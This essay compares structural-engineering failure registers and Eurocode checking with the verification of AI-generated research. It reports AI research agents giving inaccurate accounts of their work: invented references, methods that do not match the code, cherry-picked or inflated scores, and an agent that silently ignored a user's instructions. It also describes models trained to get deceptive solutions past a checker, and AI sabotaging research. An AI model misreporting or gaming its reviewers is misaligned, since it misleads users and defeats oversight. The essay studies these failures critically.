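Many later surveys start from a Swiss study of 800 cases of damage to structures, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (Matousek and Schneider, 1976). Insurance companies supplied the cases, according to *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014), so the collection is much broader than a list of famous collapses. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that about half of the cases cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs, and that in 58% of cases the damage occurred or came to light during construction.

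For each case, Matousek and Schneider asked how people had dealt with the influence that set off the damage, such as a load.

| How people had treated the influence | Share of 723 cases |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 26% |
| Considered it wrongly | 26% |
| Considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 68%. Frühwald and colleagues put the share at almost 75%, which is roughly the figure when the unknown cases are excluded. Also counting every accepted risk as a human error gives 90%. So the share of failures due to human error depends heavily on what counts as an error, even within a single set of cases.

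Errors arose about equally often in planning and design (37%) and in construction (35%). Among the 295 cases with a planning or design error, 34% involved a mistake in the structural analysis and another 34% a mistake in the concept. About 100 cases, or one in eight of the whole collection, therefore involved a faulty analysis, the kind of error that hand calculations and independent models mainly guard against.

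In *Lessons From European Failures*, Hauser (1979) reviewed an investigation of about 800 failures, almost certainly Matousek and Schneider's. He concluded that very few of the errors were unavoidable and that a little additional checking would have helped considerably in most cases. Terwel and colleagues report that Matousek and Schneider thought effective control could have prevented many of the failures.

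### Three Dutch registers

In 2003 five balconies collapsed in Maastricht and killed two people. The Dutch building industry's responses included a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes, similar to CROSS in the United Kingdom. Anyone in the industry could report a mistake through a website. Structural experts then removed the names, analysed the reports and published what they learned. Terwel and colleagues compared 189 of these reports with 401 incidents from a building-industry newspaper and 151 awards from an arbitration institute for construction disputes.

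| | Newspaper | Confidential reports | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Cases without damage | Under 10% | 84% | Under 10% |
| Main cause in design | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause in construction | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Most common time of discovery | During use (67%) | During construction (50%) | During use (67%) |

The three sources agree on construction errors but differ by a factor of four on design errors, mostly because of who reports them. Local building control officers, who often see drawings before anyone builds from them, sent in nearly 70% of the confidential reports. A newspaper has no reason to report a mistake that is corrected while still on paper, so an engineer who relied on the newspaper alone would badly underestimate how often designers make errors.

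The confidential scheme is also the only one of the three that provides much information about checks that worked, because arbitrators and journalists mostly see errors that every check missed. Of the errors reported to the scheme, 77% were found during design or construction, when a correction is still fairly cheap.

Terwel and colleagues attribute about 90% of the failures to human error. *Structural safety*, Terwel's 2014 doctoral thesis, attributes 80–85% to inadequacies in design and construction. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) gives a range of 60–90% across the wider literature. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions of error. For example, Terwel and colleagues did not count it as an error when swimming pool designers specified a stainless steel whose weakness the profession didn't yet know about. Ren also cites researchers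 who regard "human error" as a label that people apply in hindsight, which is close to Wackers's view of Sleipner.

### What the registers leave out

Frühwald and colleagues consider all such surveys incomplete and biased, because the people involved in a failure often have a strong interest in concealing the facts. By one estimate, 20,000 building mistakes occur in the Netherlands each year. The three Dutch registers together contain 741 cases from more than twenty years, which is fewer than one in 500 of the mistakes made in that time if the estimate is right. Most of the others presumably did no harm or were corrected.

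In a North American survey, *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors*, Fraczek (1979) collected 275 errors in concrete structures from consulting engineers and government agencies. In 211 of them (77%), people learned of the error because the structure collapsed, cracked, leaked, sagged or showed some other distress. The other 23% probably understates the share of errors that checks catch, because an engineer who corrects a colleague's arithmetic is unlikely to mention it in a survey years later.

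In at least 168 of the 401 failures in the Dutch newspaper cases (42%), cracks or unusual deformation were visible before the damage was complete. Sometimes people acted on these signs. At the Bos en Lommer plaza in Amsterdam, large cracks in a concrete deck led to an evacuation, and investigators then found serious flaws in the structure. The loss was only financial. But nobody has counted the structures that cracked and were fine, so the 42% doesn't show how often such signs lead to failure.

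Hindsight affects Hauser's conclusion about checking more than the other conclusions. An investigator starts from a broken structure and works back to the error, so can easily think of a check that would have found it. Someone checking beforehand doesn't know where to look, as at Sleipner, and misses some errors even in the right place. Suppose investigators judge that one more check could have caught the errors behind 60% of failures. If that check, done beforehand, finds 60% of the errors within its reach, it prevents 36% of the failures. The investigators' 60% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures the check would have prevented.

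### An audit of 75 AI-generated papers

For AI-generated research, the nearest thing to these surveys is an audit in which the auditors also produced the papers. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had five automated systems write three papers each on five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of sending data across cloud networks. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then checked the 75 papers in four ways:

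1. They reran each submitted program and compared its score with the one in the paper. They left out one problem whose scores depend on the speed of the machine, so this check covered 12 papers per system.
2. Language models read the code and looked for solutions that broke the rules of the task.
3. Software looked up every reference in academic databases.
4. Language models compared each paper's method section with its code and decided by majority vote whether they matched. Leaving out details was acceptable, but describing a different algorithm was not.

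| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

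DeepScientist invented 21% of its references. Only 39 of the 75 papers described the method that their code used. All the systems used the same language model, so most of the differences between systems must come from how each one organises the work. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while ScientistOne and the AI Scientist v2 took theirs from a database. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers in a separate stage that had no access to the code, so it made up names and descriptions for algorithms. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes picked the best score from any stage of the project. In one paper, it reported 25.39 for a program that scores 22.79.

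Ren makes the same point about construction, where different people in the same working conditions tend to make similar errors, so replacing the person seldom helps. Using a better language model may not reduce reference errors much either. In a 2023 experiment, Walters and Wilder could not find the works cited in 18% of GPT-4's references. The 21% for DeepScientist, which used a far more capable model, is no lower, although the topics and tests differed.

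Some of the mismatches are less damning than they look in the table. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed in the audit because needed files were missing, and a few scores differed only by random variation of 2–3%. The AI Scientist v2 was designed for a different task, and the team advises leaving it out of comparisons on rules and methods. Other mismatches are false statements. One DeepScientist paper claimed that higher was better on a measure of cost, which made the worst result look like the best.

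Meng and colleagues also built ScientistOne, the system that did best, and designed it around the standard their audit applies. They had to adapt the four other systems to the five problems, in two cases by changing 16 to 19 source files. These facts don't cast doubt on the invented references, and human reviewers confirmed every problem that the first three checks flagged. But they are a good reason to distrust the size of ScientistOne's lead until somebody else repeats the comparison on other problems.

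Confirming flagged problems removes false alarms but does not find errors the audit missed. In at least one case, a DeepScientist paper used a forbidden trick, rearranging a table's contents to raise its score, but only two of five automated judgments flagged it, so the audit's table counts the paper as clean. Meng and colleagues' results also contradict their claim that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems. On the cloud problem, where lower cost is better, the experts' cost is 626, AutoResearchClaw's is 690 and AI-Researcher's is 734. Eulig found the same kind of contradiction in AI agents' reports.

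An automated reviewer gave the AI Scientist v2's papers 3.1 out of 4 for clarity and ScientistOne's 3.0, so a reader could not have told the two systems' papers apart by how well they were written.

### When the agent reports that all went well

ScientistOne checks every claim before it releases a paper, but this did not prevent its one mismatch between paper and code. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the code was an ordinary routing method that never called a language model. The score was correct, so rerunning the program would not have revealed the mismatch.

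In *Science at LLM Speed*, the systems researcher Meiklejohn (2026) describes a similar failure from the user's side. He had an AI research agent study improvisation in recordings of the rock band Goose. The first attempt produced a detector for open-ended playing, which he described on a web page before it failed on 44 recordings that the agent had not used to develop it. For the second attempt, he wrote down a method and explicitly warned in it against cutting the music into fixed ninety-second sections. The agent wrote code that did this anyway and didn't mention it in any of its reports. When Meiklejohn noticed, he deleted everything, but he had already put two draft posts online and sent friends listening assignments based on the analysis.

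It is one person's account of one project, but unlike auditors of finished papers, he knew what the agent was supposed to do. Without the written method, there would have been nothing to check the code against.

False success is easiest to miss when a system grades its own work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) describes two older cases from chemistry. GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated the work of ChemCrow, an agent that gives a language model chemistry tools. The robotic laboratory A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised questions about how it had identified them.

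The survey also examined what 24 research systems make public. Twenty of them (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems choose their next step from their own results, and for seven of them that feedback is only a mechanical rerun. The one system with an outside check on that feedback predates language models. Ding and colleagues warn that their two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about what a system had released, so the release figures are more reliable. They are also more worrying, because Luo's automated auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper.

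### Invented references at two conferences

Whether a cited paper exists is about the simplest question one can ask about a piece of research. Even so, answering it at scale took the organisers of a large conference a great deal of work. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes the procedure:

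1. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, therefore looked at every flagged reference.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection, then checked all the flagged references again by hand.
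4. They rejected every paper with a confirmed invention without further review, and authors could appeal.

At least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR gives no total for the hours, but if the software flagged 1,500 papers and three people spent ten minutes on each, the work took roughly 750 hours, or nearly five months for one person working full time. All of that time went to a yes-or-no question. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer, and the conference did not attempt it.

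Estimates of how common invented references were vary widely. The organisers rejected 779 papers, or 4%, for breaking rules of any kind, only some of them for invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 300 of the submissions and found invented references in 50, or 17%. At that rate the conference would have received about 3,300 such papers. But GPTZero itself expected to find hundreds, which suggests it did not consider its 300 typical, and it has a commercial interest in a high number. The rejection count may be too low, however, because authors withdrew 5,042 papers, some of which may also have contained invented references.

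Peer reviewers had evidently not been looking for invented references. Some of the papers on GPTZero's list had average ratings of 8 out of 10. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, reviewers did catch many invented references in 2026, but the final check found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature.

These counts don't measure AI-generated research directly. An invented reference suggests that someone used a language model for the bibliography, but people may have done all the experiments. People also garbled references long before language models existed.

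### Why research has no failure rate

Researchers can calculate how often building failures kill people. The Dutch newspaper database records three deaths among people in their homes over 17 years, which in a population of 16.1 million is a risk of about one in 90 million a year. Terwel and colleagues caution that a single catastrophe could change the figure. However, few fatal collapses of homes go unnoticed, and somebody nearly always investigates them.

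No comparable failure rate exists for AI-generated research, or for research in general, because publication doesn't by itself expose a paper's errors. Replication projects come closest to measuring one, but they cover small samples of human work and take years. The audit of 75 papers measures defects in the output of five systems on five problems. Its results are useful for improving those systems, but readers can't use them to estimate how likely the next AI-generated paper is to be wrong.

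Some research errors are found quickly. Outsiders found the fault in Sakana's kernels within days because anybody could run them. Errors come to light when people use a result, so a list of known failures will include too many errors in code and too few in empirical claims or arguments, the same kind of bias as in the Dutch newspaper cases. A reader could wrongly conclude from such a list that AI systems are worst at programming.

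The consequences of an error also fall on different people. *Errors in Structural Engineering*, a 1988 review, observes that people take a strong interest in controls when whoever makes an error bears all its consequences. When the consequences are spread across a profession, people lose interest and settle for a tolerable level of failure. A developer whose system produces a paper with invented references loses little, while the volunteers who check the references and anyone who later relies on the paper bear most of the burden. Rejecting such papers outright, as the conferences now do, shifts some of that burden back to the authors.

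### What a register of AI research errors would record

The engineering registers suggest what a shared register for AI-generated research should contain. Ding and colleagues already record some of it for each system, including its autonomy, the points where people intervene, and whether its makers disclose how they selected results. An entry for an individual error would need more:

| What to record | Reason |
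|---|---|
| The system, its language model and the version | One fault can recur in many papers. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were the same wrong title, from a list supplied with the software. |
| What the AI did and what people did | An invented reference in a human study needs a different remedy from an invented experiment. |
| The stage at which the error arose | A faulty concept and a faulty calculation need different checks. |
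| The checks that the work had already passed | Over many entries, this shows which checks miss which errors. |
| Who or what found the error, and when | This separates errors that a check caught from errors that came to light through use. |
| The runs and results left out of the paper | Selective reporting doesn't show in a finished paper. |
| Later work that relied on the result | This is the nearest equivalent to damage and injuries. |
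| How many papers were checked, including sound ones | Without this number, nobody can calculate a rate. |

No register of this kind appears to be in general use, though parts of one exist. Meng and colleagues list the invented references they found, and GPTZero published one confirmed example from each of its 50 papers. Journals publish retraction notices, but these cover only errors serious enough for a journal to act on, and many AI-generated papers never appear in a journal. These sources all record errors in finished or submitted papers, whereas most entries in the Dutch confidential scheme were mistakes that somebody caught in time.

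Near misses should be easier to collect from AI systems than from builders. ScientistOne has a component that compares each claim in a draft with its source, then rewrites or removes claims that fail. Its developers could publish how many claims failed, of what type and why, without relying on people to report their own mistakes. They would have to check a sample by hand, because some failures may be false alarms. When the team ran a similar test on the numbers in its 15 finished papers, 12 of 639 failed, and at most four of the 12 were real mismatches.

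Developers may be reluctant to publish such figures, since a system with a strict verifier would appear to make more errors than one with none. The Dutch scheme dealt with a similar reluctance by removing names, but the system's name would be one of the most useful entries in a register of AI errors. An independent body could hold the names and publish only combined figures until enough developers took part. It would also need steady funding. The first centre for collecting data on structural failures, founded in Maryland in the 1980s, closed after some years when its funding ran out.

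## Theory: what safety factors cover, and research that has no design load

Human error caused most of the structural failures in the registers, but the safety factors in building codes don't allow for it. Code writers choose those factors to cover ordinary variation, such as a weak batch of concrete or an unusually snowy winter. The calculation behind the factors shows that a margin offers little protection against a serious mistake. That calculation also requires a figure for the load, and most research claims provide no way to get one.

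### How a code turns uncertainty into a margin

Nobody knows the exact strength of a beam or the heaviest load it will ever carry. Engineers describe each by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. The variance is the standard deviation squared. The reliability index, β, expresses the average gap between strength and load in standard deviations of that gap:

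β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

For example, a beam might have a mean strength of 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and carry a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

1. The average gap is 150 − 100 = 50.
2. The variances are 225 and 100, so the standard deviation of the gap is √325, or about 18.
3. β = 50 / 18.03 = 2.77.
4. If strength and load both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a β of 2.77 gives a failure chance of about 0.3%.

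EN 1990, the standard that underlies the other European structural codes (the Eurocodes), sets a higher target. Its central value for β is 3.8 over 50 years, according to *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible. That corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000.

Most designers never calculate β. They multiply the loads by partial factors, usually 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, and divide the strength by other factors. The floor beam carries 12 kilonewtons per metre of permanent load and 8 from people and furniture, so its factored load is 28.2 instead of 20, which produces a bending moment of 226 kilonewton-metres. If its strength of 270 depends mainly on steel bars, the designer divides by 1.15 and gets 235. The beam passes because this is more than 226.

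BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British version of the standard's first edition, links these factors to β. It places the design load 0.7β standard deviations above the mean load, and the design strength 0.8β standard deviations below the mean strength. For a β of 3.8, the mean load of 100 gives a design load of 126.6. If the standard deviation of the strength stays at 10% of its mean, the mean strength must be about 182, whereas the full formula would require only 177. The shortcut requires 3% more strength, but it lets whoever sets the snow load do so without knowing whether the roof is timber or steel.

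In practice, code writers took most of the factors from long building experience and only later compared them with the theory. Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues write in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, in a passage that Formichi quotes, that a purely economic optimisation would have raised the factor for snow from 1.5 to 2.35 and lowered the one for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.2. They advised caution, partly because they saw no urgent reason to change in the record of existing buildings. National authorities choose the target reliability, and Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) write in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that the right targets are still under discussion. Engineers can tolerate this uncertainty because buildings designed to similar rules have stood for generations, whereas AI-generated research has no comparable record.

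### The same beam with a gross error

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone makes a gross error that halves the beam's strength, such as leaving out half of the steel.

1. With the error, the mean strength is 75 and its standard deviation 7.5.
2. β = (75 − 100) / √(56.25 + 100) = −2. The beam is now weaker than its average load, and it fails about 98% of the time.
3. The total failure chance is 0.99 × 0.28% + 0.01 × 97.7%, or about 1.25%.
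4. If a check catches 80% of such errors, only 0.2% of beams still contain one, and the total falls to about 0.5%.

The designer could instead make the beam stronger. The table compares the two remedies.

| Mean strength | Ordinary variation only | With gross errors, no check | With gross errors, and a check that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.28% | 1.25% | 0.47% |
| 177 (β = 3.8) | 0.007% | 0.81% | 0.17% |
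| 200 | 0.0004% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

Raising the strength from 150 to 177 makes ordinary failures almost 40 times rarer but reduces failures overall by only about a third. To match the check through strength alone, the designer would need a beam a third stronger. Once the beam meets the target of 3.8, a check would have to catch more than 99% of the gross errors for the remaining ones to cause fewer failures than ordinary variation does.

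The result depends on the 1% and the halving, which are both invented figures. An error that removed only a fifth of the original beam's strength would make it collapse about one time in ten, so safety margins do absorb many smaller errors.

The first edition of EN 1990 describes the calculated failure probabilities as notional and states that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the partial factors don't account for. The current edition also makes no allowance for gross human errors and refers designers to an annex on quality management.

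### More checking where failure would cost more

That annex ties the depth of checking to the consequences of failure. The table combines the first edition with CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the current edition. DCL stands for design check level.

| Consequence class | Examples | Target β over 50 years | Failure chance | Who checks, first edition | Level in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
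| CC1 | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 | The designer | DCL1, self-checking |
| CC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | Other people in the same organisation | DCL2, normal independent checking |
| CC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | A different organisation (third-party checking) | DCL3, extended independent checking |

The current edition adds a class at each end, CC0 and CC4. Besides design check levels, it has design qualification and experience levels (DQL) for the people who do the work, execution classes (EXC) for construction, and inspection levels (IL). BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) is the latest British version, though the first edition remains the normal standard in the UK until 30 March 2028. The annex is guidance. Each country decides how to apply it and may define what "independent" means. CYS's *Cyprus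 National Annex 1997 1* (2026), for example, sets DCL3 as the minimum for foundations and earthworks in the most demanding geotechnical category.

A country could also protect concert halls by raising the design loads by 10%, but under the first edition, other measures such as stricter checking are normally preferred for the highest class. The example beam supports this, because the check lowers its chance of failure from 1.25% to 0.47%, while 10% more strength would lower it only to about 0.95%. The standard also allows a lighting mast to have a low reliability target, to save money, combined with more supervision than its class requires.

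The draft specifies what a checker should cover, including the loads, the structural model, the ground conditions, and whether the drawings match the calculations. Where appropriate, the checker should make separate calculations instead of reading the designer's. The check should concentrate on the parts whose failure would do the most harm.

Mo proposes something similar for research by AI agents. Software would check every result for consistency and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flags, and would fully review high-stakes claims. An agent would also have to stop for review at certain points, such as when it moves from exploring ideas to testing one, or after a set number of experiments.

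Mo's proposal to give lighter oversight to agents that people have already verified extensively in a field fits the engineering model badly. EN 1990 calls for both more experienced designers and more checking as the consequences of failure grow, and doesn't let one replace the other. Sleipner is a good argument for the stricter rule, since Norwegian Contractors had already completed eleven such platforms when Statoil cut its own review hours.

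The other difficulty is knowing the stakes. An architect knows whether a building will be a barn or a concert hall, but the author of a paper may not know who will rely on it. A reviewer could lightly check a minor result about training small models, and a company could later use that result to decide how to supervise a large one. The sensible remedy is to set the class when somebody proposes to use the result, much as a barn needs a new assessment before it hosts concerts.

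### What a design load does, and what might replace it

For snow and wind, EN 1990 normally starts from a value that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, which meteorologists estimate from long records. Over 50 years, the weather has a 64% chance of exceeding that value at least once, which is one reason for the factor of 1.5. Traffic loads are based on measurements of real vehicles. People other than the designer set these figures before the design begins, in units that engineers can compare directly with strength.

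Part of the work is imagining how people will use the structure, and even a mature code lacks standard loads for unusual uses. Under the first edition, designers of footbridges consider a group of about 8 to 15 people walking normally. For some bridges, they must also allow for streams of pedestrians or for festivals. The standard gives a comfort limit for vertical shaking (0.7 metres per second squared) but no rule for checking choreographed events, which are left to special studies.

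Some research does have the equivalent of a design load. A formal theorem lists its assumptions and has to hold whenever they do. A cryptographic scheme has a security target, such as requiring 2¹²⁸ steps for an attacker to break it. For other claims, a few things could serve as the design load.

One is a required effect size, the smallest effect that would make a result worth using. The agent's training method raised a score from 78% to 84%. Suppose a company will adopt it only if the true gain is at least 3 points, and assume the measured gain of 6 points is the best estimate of the true gain. On a test with 2,000 questions, the gain has a standard deviation of about 1.24 points, so β = (6 − 3) / 1.24 = 2.4, and the chance that the true gain is below 3 points is about 0.8%. With 200 questions, β is 0.77 and the chance is 22%.

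This is a real reliability index, and it has the same gap as the engineers' one. If there is also a 10% chance that the test questions were in the training data and the method does nothing, the total chance of falling short is about 11% with 2,000 questions and still more than 10% with two million. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, mainly because a fibre-optic cable was badly connected. The result lay six standard deviations from the speed of light, a difference that ordinary measurement error would produce about once in a billion tries.

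Held-out tests, which use questions the author hasn't seen, come closer to a codified load because someone else can set them in advance. But a snow load is based on records of the kind of snow the roof will carry, whereas held-out questions often come from the same source as the training questions. If users ask something different, the method has been tested under the wrong load. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse, because the author learns a little about the hidden questions from each score.

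An author can also state the conditions in which a claim should hold, so that users can compare them with their own. In Naser's (2026) *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, an engineer uses a machine-learning model to predict forces in steel connections and limits it to certain grades of steel, standard connection types, and buildings with either moment frames or braced frames. In another of Naser's examples, an owner turns part of a floor into high-density storage eighteen months after the building opens. If the engineer has disclosed the limits of the method, the people who assess the change know what to recheck.

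Stating the conditions under which a claim holds makes it easier to use safely, but isn't evidence that the claim holds under those conditions. An author can also make the conditions so narrow that nobody's case meets them. Similarly, an author who chooses the required effect size after seeing the result can always choose one that the result meets. Someone other than the author therefore has to set both requirements, but a research claim often has no known user to set them when the work is done.

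### Whether checking is easier than producing

Without a load to test against, reviewers have to judge the work itself. People disagree about how hard that is, and much of the argument concerns alignment research.

In *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it, and included academic research among his examples. A reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months to write. But how much easier reviewing is depends on how sure the reviewer wants to be that the paper is correct. Human reviewers who find a quarter to a third of planted errors are quick partly because they miss the rest.

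In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an AI system's output and evaluating the process that produced it, for example by studying how the system was trained and how it behaves elsewhere. He expects people to evaluate empirical research fairly well, because experiments provide feedback, but to have more trouble with conceptual work. He hopes AI systems can first do a great deal of empirical research, including research on better evaluation methods, which people can then use on the harder questions. He treats an AI that deliberately does bad work as a separate danger, since methods that are good at catching honest mistakes may not catch sabotage.

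John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, rejects the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Anybody can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. So producing a good answer can be easy even when no method can check every possible answer. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he adds that the client's understanding limits what delegation can achieve, because someone who doesn't understand a problem may ask for the wrong thing and can't tell an expert from someone who merely sounds confident.

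Few building owners could follow a finite element analysis, but they delegate the work every day and their buildings stay up. To evaluate it, they rely on codes, independent checkers, and a profession that has learned from visible failures. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest where no such profession exists yet. In *TASTE*, experienced researchers at first agreed about safety proposals little more often than they would have by chance, which suggests that conceptual alignment research is still in that position.

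The checker in the program example doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If programmers may use only loops that run a fixed number of times, every program stops, and a simple tool can confirm that a program follows the rule. The rule also excludes some useful programs that would have stopped. In the same way, reviewers could refuse research that arrives in a form they can't check, even if some of it is right.

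### Research in separately checkable parts

Ma's "blueprints" are a proposal of this kind. The prototype has seven types of entry, including claims, evidence, assumptions and risks, and five types of link, such as "supports" and "contradicts". For the agent's training method, the claim would be that it raises scores by 6 points, and the evidence would be the two scores. One assumption would be that no test question appeared in the training data. A reviewer who doubts that assumption attaches a risk to it, and the author must answer the risk or downgrade the claim. Someone else can rerun the code in the meantime. Software flags any claim marked as supported that has nothing supporting it, but it can't check whether the support is good.

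The case for this is partly economic. Someone writing a prose paper works out the structure of the argument once, but every reader has to reconstruct it. Ma also argues that better AI won't solve the problem by itself, because careless authors can keep using worse systems and a better generator produces many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine each one.

Ma acknowledges that an AI system can generate a plausible blueprint just as it can generate plausible prose, and that the hardest step of an argument can go unnoticed within one large entry. Blueprints also help check only whether a claim is valid, not whether it is new or important.

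Engineers already check structures in parts. This works for the simple floor beam, which presses down on each wall with 80 kilonewtons (20 × 8 / 2), because an engineer checking a wall for vertical load needs to know only that force and where it acts. Research has no equivalent of that force, because when one part of an argument passes a result to the next, the conditions attached to the result matter too, and a decision about cleaning the data can affect every later step.

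Small doubts also accumulate. If a conclusion needs 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right after checking, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%, assuming errors are independent. The connections between sound parts can also be faulty. Sleipner failed near the joint between two walls, and the Florida bridge failed at the joint between a diagonal and the deck. A blueprint at least shows where the joints are, but somebody has to be responsible for checking them.

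### An author trained on the checker's verdicts

The beam example used a check that catches 80% of gross errors whatever the designer does. That is reasonable if designers' mistakes don't depend on what the checker will notice. The assumption may fail for an AI system that gets many attempts, or whose developer trains it on the checker's verdicts.

Suppose 10% of a system's papers are wrong, and a reviewer accepts every sound paper and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted papers are then wrong. Suppose the system also rewrites each rejected paper without correcting the error, and each new version has a 20% chance of acceptance. After ten attempts, the reviewer has accepted 89% of the wrong papers, and about 9% of the accepted papers are wrong. The reviewer is as accurate as before on each reading but now provides almost no protection. The real effect would be smaller if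 the reviewer always recognises some errors, because resubmitting those papers wouldn't help.

Training can go further, because it changes how the system writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way a smaller model could check. They sometimes rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, and sometimes for incorrect solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. This suggests that AI can learn to write checkable work, but also that it can learn to get past a checker. However, school problems are much shorter than research papers, and each has a known answer.

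Human designers also work to satisfy a checker. They trim a structure until it only just passes the code, so economical designs tend to rely on any rule that is too generous, although wind loads are not directed at a structure's weakest joint. The difference from AI-generated research is one of degree, but it is large. A designer submits a few versions of a building and rarely knows what the checker overlooks, while a developer can run thousands of attempts against the same automated reviewer.

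### Licences and liability

A structural engineer who signs a bad design can lose the right to practise and may have to pay damages. Naser argues that machine learning does not change the engineer's duties, but that documentation affects how a court would treat the engineer. In his first thought experiment, two engineers produce identical steel connections. The first compares the model's output with hand calculations, sets upper and lower bounds where no simple formula exists, and records the reason for each override. A third engineer could reproduce the first engineer's design without the model. The second copies the output of a vendor's web portal, makes a few spot checks, and cites the vendor's claim of 95% reliability.

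Naser thinks a dispute over the first design would depend on whether the engineer had been as careful as a competent professional. In the second case, a claimant could argue that the design was a defective product, and the engineer's care in following the vendor's instructions might not be a defence. These are an engineering professor's thought experiments, not court decisions, but they help distinguish using a tool from passing on its output.

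Mo applies a similar principle to research. AI systems may contribute, but a paper should name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. This works only if that person has time to verify it. FARS produced a paper every 2.3 hours, and somebody who signed papers at that rate would be closer to Naser's second engineer than to the first.

An AI system can't fear losing a licence, as Mo points out, but its developer can withdraw it. Withdrawing a faulty version is in one respect more effective than striking off an engineer, because it stops every copy from repeating the same mistake. A developer could also pay damages, although the harm from a wrong paper is usually much harder to trace than the harm from a fallen bridge.

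However, copying engineering liability in full would be a mistake. An unsafe building is always a failure, but good researchers are often wrong, and penalizing every wrong conclusion would discourage people from testing risky ideas. It makes more sense to hold people liable for false statements about what they or their systems did, such as invented data or undisclosed runs.

### Differences that could be built away

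Licences and liability are institutions that legislatures, journals and insurers could adapt for AI-generated research. Structural engineers didn't always have them either. Matching the depth of checking to the consequences of an error is also mainly a matter of organisation, provided somebody reassesses a result before anyone uses it for something new.

Reviewers can only partly solve the problem of an AI author trained on its checker. They can limit resubmissions, require a record of every attempt, and keep some checks hidden from the system and out of its training. But a developer who discards systems that fail a hidden check selects for systems that pass it, so a check that guides development is no longer completely independent evidence. Reviewers would have to keep replacing the hidden checks, which is feasible where new test questions are easy to produce but very difficult where each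 check is a clinical trial.

The missing design load is a practical problem for some claims and a problem of principle for others. A company that wants a faster program or a hospital that wants a better treatment can state in advance what the result must achieve and under what conditions. But nobody can list all the future uses of a general explanation of how models learn, and we have no past measurements from which to set a load for claims about AI systems much more capable than today's. Engineers can specify how much snow a roof must carry because people have measured snow for a long time, but better organisation can't produce such records for a system that doesn't exist.
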